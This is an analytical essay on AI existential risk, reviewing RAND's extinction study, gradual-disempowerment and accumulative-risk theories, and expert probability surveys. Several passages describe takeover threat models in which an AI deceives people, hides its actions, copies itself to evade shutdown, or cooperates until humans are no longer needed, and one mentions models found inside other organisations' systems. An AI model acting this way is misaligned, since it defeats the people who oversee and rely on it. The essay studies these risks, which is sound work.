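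Agents that write code faster may still lack the ideas that Newport thinks are missing. Critics of the intelligence explosion have proposed other bottlenecks, which *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* sorts into limits on computing power, physical limits and limits on knowledge. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which limits how quickly they can speed up the economy.

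Many experts think AI could get past these obstacles. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 of them estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought that, once AI outperformed people at most tasks, there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. These are opinions, and the survey predates the coding agents of 2026.

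Newport may be right that important ideas are missing. But he can't assume that humans will have to find all of them at human speed, and without that assumption, the missing ideas are a weak reason to rule out superintelligence within a decade. The same evidence doesn't show that superintelligence is coming by 2030 either.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Even a superintelligence would need a way to kill people. In 2025 RAND, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether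 AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

They examined nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate, including deliberate geoengineering:

| Method | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone or irradiate all usable farmland |
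| Engineered pandemics | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Faster ordinary climate change | No | People could move, if necessary to the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in sufficient quantity | Somebody would have to make hundreds of millions of tonnes without international monitors noticing |

A pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer's team thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 alive, the pandemic would have to spare one person in 2 million instead of one in 10,000. The remaining survivors would also be the hardest to infect, because they would have hidden.

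The team found two methods that it couldn't rule out, so it failed to confirm its hypothesis. But Vermeer concluded that both would be immensely difficult, and that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". He wrote that to succeed, the AI would have to do all four of these things: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep going after the society that maintained it had collapsed.

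This is a serious problem for any argument that goes straight from an unforeseen failure to extinction. It doesn't quite refute such arguments, because Vermeer also thinks that somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally", even though the AI couldn't then cause extinction by accident.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the study had modelled the wrong kind of attack. Conquerors rarely kill all their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. An AI could take control in a similar way and then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

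The Dutch example makes conquest look too easy, because a German army had already been fighting its way across the country for four days. The Dutch were also free again five years later. But they had allies abroad, and humanity wouldn't have any if an AI took over the whole world. The reply's strongest point is that RAND's isolated communities survive by hiding until the danger passes, which doesn't help if it never does.

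An AI that already ruled the world could cause human extinction without aiming to, by using up the planet, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. It would still need factories, power stations and mines that could run without people, so RAND's requirements about physical control and independence from humans also apply when extinction is a side effect.

The Observatory also objects that RAND considered only three kinds of threat, although a superintelligence might think of others. This is true, but hard to apply, because no study can rule out methods that nobody has thought of, and the mere possibility of such methods is not evidence of how likely they are. One reader asked the Observatory for a single concrete example. The Observatory concedes that its own scenario is speculative, and calls this an "inherently frustrating property" of the subject.

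### Checkpoints

Some critics think that people would have many chances to intervene before an AI could do without them. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive. One species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing the environment, and they argue that AI can't currently do any of these to us. People supply its electricity, chips and buildings, so a superintelligence would need us as we need the plants that produce our oxygen, and would want to preserve us. It could dispense with us only if machines ran everything from mining to chip-making. People could stop at each major step towards such an economy, and before any decision to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

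They also deny that the more intelligent species always wins. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants altered the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. This is a good counterexample to the idea that intelligence alone decides which species survive. It also shows that one species can help drive others extinct as an unintended side effect.

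Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in the checkpoints that come after superintelligence. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, deceive people into helping it, hack into weapons systems, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. The checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

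Their case against the later checkpoints relies heavily on defining superintelligence as being better than people at everything, which includes getting round them. But hacking a mine's computers won't produce copper if the mine still needs miners, and an AI that persuades people to dig depends on them for a while longer. Richards and colleagues are right that physical dependence would slow an AI down.

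An AI that needed people could wait, cooperating with them until it no longer needed them. Meanwhile, businesses would be automating mines and factories because doing so was profitable, and none of those investments would look like a decision about human survival. Rendall and colleagues fear that competition between the United States and China would make this process even harder to stop, because each country would be afraid of falling behind.

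The events of 2026 provide some evidence for both sides. OpenAI suspended some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, at considerable cost, which is more than any laboratory did in 2023. A company can evidently use a checkpoint when it gets a clear enough warning. But checkpoints depend on somebody noticing a problem, and Anthropic's models had been inside other organisations' systems for about three months before anyone found out.

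### Viruses, bombs and AI

Benthall thinks that warnings about extinction put AI in the wrong place. He uses a standard formula for risk:

*risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability*

The hazard is the probability that the danger occurs, the exposure is what is at stake, and the vulnerability is the share of the exposure that the danger would destroy. If an engineered pandemic has a 2% chance of occurring in a given year and would kill a tenth of the 8 billion people exposed to it, the risk is 0.02 × 8 billion × 0.1, or 16 million expected deaths.

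The direct hazard in this example is the virus, just as it would be the bombs if AI helped to set off a nuclear war. AI contributes by making the hazard more likely, for instance by making a virus cheaper to design. Benthall points out that if such a virus is possible, people might eventually design it without AI. He finds it odd that the fear of extinction has led to alarm about AI and not about the neglect of epidemiology and nuclear disarmament. AI researchers have no special authority on whether a virus could kill everyone, which is a question for biologists.

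The arithmetic partly supports him. If AI doubled the chance of a pandemic to 4%, but better vaccines and surveillance halved the share of people it would kill, the risk would still be 16 million expected deaths. Those defences would also work against a virus that AI hadn't helped create. Vermeer recommends similar measures, including fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance.

But "only later" could make an enormous difference. If AI brings a dangerous virus forward by 30 years, people lose 30 years to prepare. AI could also make several hazards more likely at once, and a vaccine doesn't protect people from a bomb. So it makes sense both to restrict what AI can do with biology and to prepare for pandemics. Benthall supports regulating AI and doesn't suggest otherwise.

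The formula works less well for an AI that is trying to cause harm. Estimating the hazard and the vulnerability separately and multiplying them is reasonable for a virus, because a virus doesn't seek out the people who have stayed indoors. A hostile AI could look for whatever people had defended least and choose its hazard accordingly, and each improved defence would give it a reason to try something else. For an AI that set out to dominate people, Benthall suggests studying how people have resisted domination in the past and how easily they could sabotage an AI's supplies of energy and parts.

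## Harm that builds up across many systems

Companies, governments and customers each choose which AI systems to use and what to connect them to, but nobody plans the result as a whole. Some researchers think this combination of systems could permanently harm humanity without a sudden takeover, even if every AI system in it did what its owner wanted.

### The flash crash

Something similar happened on a small scale in American financial markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. Then one firm set a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth more than $4 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

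According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 9,000 in the next. If frightened traders then passed the same contracts back and forth and the volume doubled, it would sell 18,000, even though no new buyers had arrived. A person selling $4 billion of contracts would probably have slowed down when the price collapsed.

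Other traders profit from price differences between markets, and their trades spread the disruption within minutes. Many firms stopped trading, and some shares changed hands at absurd prices. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) puts the fall in the value of American shares at more than $1 trillion. Most of that value returned the same afternoon, after an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the agencies that investigated, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

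The crash shows that many programs can together produce a result that nobody wanted. It is a poor guide to how bad such results can get, because an exchange can cancel trades afterward, while harm such as a famine can't be undone. The market also had regulators with authority over all of it, who soon introduced new safeguards, whereas nobody has that kind of authority over AI in the world economy.

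### Harm with no one developer at fault

Critch and Russell use the crash as an example in their classification of AI harms that affect a whole society. They sort these harms by whether a single group is accountable for the technology and, if so, by what that group expected and intended. Apart from the crash, the examples here are hypothetical.

| Type of harm | Who is behind the technology | Example |
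|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single accountable group | The flash crash |
| Bigger than expected | A group that expected no major effect on society | A company generates hate speech to test a filter, and the collection leaks |
| Worse than expected | A group that expected a major effect, but a good one | An email assistant learns that anxious users accept more of its suggestions |
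| Wilful indifference | A group that foresees harm as a side effect and goes ahead | A company ignores its staff's warnings about a profitable product |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals who intend harm | Terrorists build an AI weapon |
| State weaponisation | A government that intends harm | An army uses AI in a war |

In every row of the table except the top one, there is somebody to regulate, sue or stop. Critch and Russell illustrate the top row with a story about a free program that predicts whether a person will be arrested in the next year. Employers, who only want to avoid risky hires, use it to screen applicants. People with bad scores can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests make its predictions look accurate.

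A second story, "The Production Web", extends the idea to the whole economy. Managers let software run their companies because it does the job better, and companies that keep people in charge go out of business. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they can operate without human input. For years this makes life better, with cheap goods and generous severance pay. Eventually the firms begin to use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, but by then people depend on them too heavily to switch them off. Critch and Russell compare this to the fossil-fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down.

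In this story, misaligned and opaque AI contributes to the disaster, along with competition. The firms pursue a mixture of profit, size and status that their software learned by imitating human executives, and auditors can't work out what the software is doing. But fixing the misalignment and opacity might not be enough, since a firm that faithfully served its shareholders would still have a reason to buy the farmland.

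### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers have long studied accidents of this kind. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes one at a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water to a reactor. If anything went wrong, the computer was programmed to sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, just after it had added the catalyst and started to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and left the water at a trickle, as programmed, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

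Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to explain such accidents. It treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers list the states that a system must never enter, such as a reactor with catalyst but too little cooling. They write a constraint to rule out each one, then check that some person or program can enforce it. That person or program needs an accurate picture of the system, feedback to keep the picture up to date, and a way to act in time. At the English plant, the constraint was missing. In the flash crash, the selling program had feedback about volume but not price, and no constraint stopped it from selling as prices collapsed.

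In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson includes fault trees among the older tools whose assumptions about accidents are no longer complete, because those tools are mainly for finding parts that fail. Someone who uses a fault tree to map how AI could cause a catastrophe could therefore miss the ways it could happen while every part works.

Constraints can also weaken over time. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, the plant's owners had eliminated refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff to save money. Leveson points out that a series of separate decisions, none of them intended to make the plant dangerous, brought it to a point where almost any slip could cause a disaster. A worker's failure to insert a disc during pipe cleaning set off the leak, but she argues that something else would have caused an accident if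 that hadn't.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the method to AI. They agree that each AI might operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard. But so far they have analysed only a simple case, in which people supervise one process that contains an AI, and have left systems with many agents or no single controller for later. This is a large gap, because a constraint is useless if nobody can enforce it.

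### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks that a whole civilisation could go the way of Bhopal. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Decisive risk is the danger of one abrupt, enormous event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Accumulative risk is danger that builds up through many smaller AI-driven harms which together weaken a society. It has four steps:

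1. AI systems cause local disruptions, such as fraud, job losses or security breaches.
2. The disruptions make one another worse and reduce society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover.
3. A shock arrives that a healthier society would have survived.
4. Failures cascade from one part of society to the next, and it never recovers.

A simplified power grid shows why the second step matters. Suppose four lines can each carry up to 100 units of electricity. If each is carrying 60 and one fails, the other three carry 80 each and the lights stay on. If each is carrying 80, the same failure pushes the other three to about 107, so they fail too. The main reason for the blackout is that the lines were already so heavily loaded, which an investigator would miss by looking only at the line that failed first.

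Kasirzadeh's main scenario, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack smart fridges and mirrors to break into homes, and governments watch everybody. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

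Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Errors in AI systems spread the damage to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation breaks down, possibly for good.

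The middle of this scenario is the most convincing part, because people who don't trust their government or the news would cope worse with a long blackout. The trigger is less convincing. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a catastrophe for a healthy society too, so it's hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed. The ending is also weak, because Kasirzadeh doesn't explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding. Bostrom thinks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain this.

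She does respond to the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She argues that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to doubt that a collapse would stay in one place, but it isn't much evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The world recovered from COVID-19, partly because countries could share vaccines and research.

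### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) better explains why a slow decline might be impossible to reverse. David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, co-wrote it. The paper starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think these systems' dependence on human work matters more, though it is less visible. If AI did the work, that dependence would disappear.

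In the economy, companies supply coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because they have jobs. When Kulveit and colleagues were writing, about 60% of American economic output went to pay for labour. If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at nearly everything, firms that keep human staff will lose out to firms that don't. In one of their models, wages rise at first and then collapse, so the early stages could seem beneficial.

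Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that get most of their money from oil and don't have to listen to their citizens as much. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might be similar, and if its police were machines, they wouldn't refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Communities that adopt ruinous ideas tend to fail, and the ideas disappear with them. This has always limited how destructive an idea in human culture can be. But an idea that AI systems created and passed on to one another could survive even if it were disastrous for people.

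This harm can occur without any AI malfunctioning or seeking power. A purchasing agent could cut costs, a tax agent could collect revenue and a companion app could keep its user happy, all as intended, while people's influence shrank. This would be a passive loss of control across a whole civilisation. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers want wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

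The obvious remedy is to tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend completely on a government that no longer depended on them. That wouldn't necessarily end democracy. Norway has grown rich on oil and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so its experience doesn't really show what happens when a state stops needing its people.

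The further the process goes, the worse the result would be. Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable and perhaps richer than today, but have less and less say in what the economy produces or how the state governs them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

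### Could a slow decline kill everyone?

Kulveit and colleagues write that gradual disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", but they say little about the final steps. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) illustrate how those steps might go with a story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Around 2030, robots take over most jobs and, in many places, gain legal rights and the vote. Landowners find that solar panels for machines earn more than crops. People protest, but they are poor and heavily outnumbered, and the machines kill those who turn to violence. Within a few years, most of the remaining humans have starved or died from other side effects of the machine economy.

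This scenario avoids two of the difficulties that RAND identified, because machines gain control of mines and factories through ordinary commerce and nobody needs to aim for extinction. But some people might still survive. Critch and Tsimerman define "omnicide" as the killing of all *or almost all* humans, and a few thousand people who fished and farmed on remote islands could outlast the collapse of commercial agriculture. For everyone to die, the machines would have to keep taking land or poisoning the environment until nowhere was habitable.

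If these accounts are even roughly right, ordinary failures could do permanent damage even without a rogue superintelligence. Someone who worries about failures that nobody designed and someone who worries about the permanent loss of humanity's future could be worrying about the same events, and in that sense the two framings are compatible.

"Extinction" is the wrong word for the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, which leaves survivors, and for a future in which people live comfortably but have no power. The remedies also differ. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, much like the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the work outside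 AI laboratories, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's basic needs are met. A government that prepared only for a rogue superintelligence could neglect both the monitoring and these social measures.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both treat people as onlookers. In his view, they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, regulation and open conflict. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike over AI, and opponents of AI development have gone on hunger strike. Jedlička also thinks the European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, may absorb job losses better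 than the United States, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

He overstates how much they leave out. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues spend a section on whether the economy, the state and culture could keep one another in check. They think the pressure to adopt AI would affect all three at once. Companies that profit from AI can lobby governments and advertise to the public, countries that are slow to adopt it risk falling behind those that aren't, and a government with enough AI could stop a protest before it started.

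The history doesn't clearly favour either side. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was mostly short-lived. Workers later won the vote and shorter hours, partly because factories and armies needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that leverage to disappear, but people would still have much of it during the early years of automation and could use it then to secure rights that would be harder to take away later. Jedlička, however, suspects that the worst upheavals may come before advanced AI arrives, from people's expectations of it.

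### Where is the point of no return?

Both accounts depend on a threshold beyond which society can't recover, and nobody has measured it. Kasirzadeh leaves that to later research, and Kulveit and colleagues list it among their open questions. Engineers know how much load a power line can carry, but nobody knows how much damage public trust in courts or elections can take, so nobody can tell how close a society is to the threshold. This also makes the theory difficult to disprove, because another year without a collapse is what you would expect if the harm were still building up.

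Kasirzadeh answers the complaint that her theory is too complicated to be useful by saying that the world really is this complicated, and that better monitoring and computer simulations could reveal warning signs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring things such as workers' share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws have become. These measurements could show whether people are losing influence, but not how much they can lose before the loss is permanent.

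Without a threshold, almost any harm could count as existential. For example, a deepfake scam makes people less trusting, which makes society less resilient and more likely to collapse. Kasirzadeh says that not all social harms have existential implications and that she chose those that could seriously affect whole systems. This restriction is sensible, but she gives no test for deciding which harms qualify.

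An existential risk factor, in Ord's terms, makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. If widespread disinformation raised the chance of a permanent collapse this century from 1% to 1.2%, that increase would be a strong reason to fight disinformation, even though the disinformation itself was survivable. A biased hiring program might not measurably raise the risk, but it would still be unfair to the people it turned away.

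## What the probability estimates measure

Another objection to the word "extinction" is that it makes an improbable outcome sound likely. The word doesn't specify a probability, but since September 2026 it has often appeared next to one, usually between 10% and 25%. Most of these figures are answers to different questions, although they look like competing answers to the same one. Nobody can check any of them against past cases.

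### The figures in the headlines

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for every human dying, Christiano's 15% is for an irreversible loss of control, and Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes another estimate from Amodei, a range of 10% to 25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic".

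One person could roughly agree with Hubinger, Bengio and Amodei at once, for example by assigning a 10% chance to AI killing everyone, a further 10% to a catastrophe that leaves survivors, and another 5% to an outcome that is very bad but not catastrophic.

Other estimates differ too widely for wording to explain. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while LeCun thinks it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios. Hinton, who has given an estimate himself, told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess", which applies to low estimates as much as high ones.

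### What AI researchers said in 2023

A survey can show what people across a profession guess, including those whom journalists don't interview, though their answers are still guesses rather than measurements. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 responded, or 15% of those the emails reached.

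Each participant got one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit:

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
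| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer. The means are much higher because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers.

None of these questions is about extinction alone. A researcher who thought there was a 5% chance of permanent disempowerment and no chance of extinction would have answered 5%. If respondents expected a quarter of these outcomes to be extinctions, which is Greenblatt's estimate for AI takeovers, a 5% answer would imply a little over a 1% chance of extinction.

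Katja Grace, who leads the survey, accepts this criticism. In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) explains that the researchers wanted to include scenarios that effectively end humanity even if some people are still alive. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low, since some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments. Anyone who quotes the survey as showing a 5% chance of extinction is therefore claiming more than the researchers did.

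Nearly everyone answered a fourth question, about how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Across the four questions, 38% to 51% of researchers gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance.

The answers are not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second question in the table describes a narrower event than the first and can't be more probable. Yet the people who got the second question gave higher numbers, and the same thing happened in the 2022 survey. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were random and large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.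 Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

Wording affected the survey's timelines even more. The 2047 forecast mentioned earlier, for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people, came from a question about *tasks*. A question about *occupations* produced a date of 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Her best evidence is that researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so campaigners can't have produced the result by responding in large numbers. But it is a little disconcerting that people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median.

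A separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts who were highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. The 5% estimate is good evidence of what AI researchers think, but much weaker evidence of how likely the outcome is.

These answers are also more than three years old. A journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues came out in October 2025, but it reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but no post listed on the AI Impacts blog reports them.

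### How far a change of wording can move the answer

The most extreme known effect of wording comes from a survey of American college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions. Respondents asked for a percentage gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

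AI researchers are probably less easily swayed by the format of the question, since they work with probabilities. Grace also points out that a researcher who meant one in a million, but felt obliged to give a whole number, would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair defence of the survey's median, but it doesn't show which format produces more accurate answers, or which of their own two answers members of the public should believe.

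Forecasts also depend on what people assume society will do about the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% on a version of the first AI Impacts question, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to ignore any precautions. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the added word.

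A study described by the University of Queensland (2026) separated these assumptions. If nobody acted to reduce the risks over the next five years, experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic precautions, the number fell to five. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. This is a low bar compared with extinction, since Hurricane Katrina alone caused more than $100 billion in damage.

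A low forecast can therefore mean that the forecaster expects people to prevent the disaster. Citing such a forecast as a reason not to work on prevention would be a mistake.

### Asking about catastrophe and extinction separately

The best attempt to keep the outcomes apart is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and participants estimated the chance of extinction separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for all causes combined, which appear here with those for AI:

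| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts (AI experts for the AI rows) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

These numbers support critics who think that "extinction" is the wrong name for the typical AI disaster. AI experts judged extinction to be about a quarter as likely as catastrophe, and superforecasters judged it to be less than a fifth as likely. So even the experts, who were the more worried group, expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. The comparison is rough because it uses medians, and the person in the middle may be different for each question.

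The AI experts' median estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts also disagreed among themselves: a quarter of them gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that few participants changed their minds during months of argument, in teams and with prizes for accuracy and persuasion. Their views did not converge, though the organisers had hoped they would.

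There are reasons to discount both groups' estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that gives existential risk high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange conclusions. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions that resolve within about two years, whereas 2100 was 78 years away.

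The institute returned to the subject in May and June 2026 with a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's probability that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within a five-year period:

| Pace of AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
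| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the 10% in the last row isn't an estimate of extinction, because a disaster that killed 900 million people would count. The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster gave it 70%, so superforecasters aren't generally complacent about AI.

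Summaries of such forecasts can easily misstate what the experts predicted. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the experts had instead been asked what share of the panel would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description. Predicting a vote is different from estimating the probability of an event, and the institute later corrected the wording.

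### Why a good record on AI progress isn't enough

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public, and both underestimated AI progress.

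Forecasts of AI test scores for 2025 were sometimes very close and sometimes too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the score was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

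The tournament's results weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction, since that case rested on their record. The results also give anyone who expected slow progress a reason to raise their estimate of the risk. The 2026 panel's figures for a catastrophe, for 2100, were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepted those figures and considered slow and rapid progress equally likely would have an overall estimate of 6%. If they then learned that progress was rapid, their estimate would rise to 10%.

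But no benchmark tests the 10% estimate, which depends on whether very capable AI would turn against people, whether anyone would stop it, and how many people would die if nobody did. A forecaster could predict next year's mathematics scores exactly without knowing the answer to any of these questions.

The tournament's most and least worried participants disagreed sharply about extinction from AI but agreed surprisingly often on 45 shorter-term indicators. If both groups expect much the same events over the next few years, those events will do little to show which group is right about extinction.

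### Do the numbers mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, none of which works for extinction from AI.

A forecaster can estimate a probability from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as a car insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. AI has never wiped out a species like ours, and the nearest comparisons, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, reveal little about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend based on deaths AI has already caused would probably produce a tiny number, but it would describe today's systems, not the ones people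 fear.

A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck during recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extend that relationship to larger asteroids. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI, because the unknowns include future inventions and what governments will do about them.

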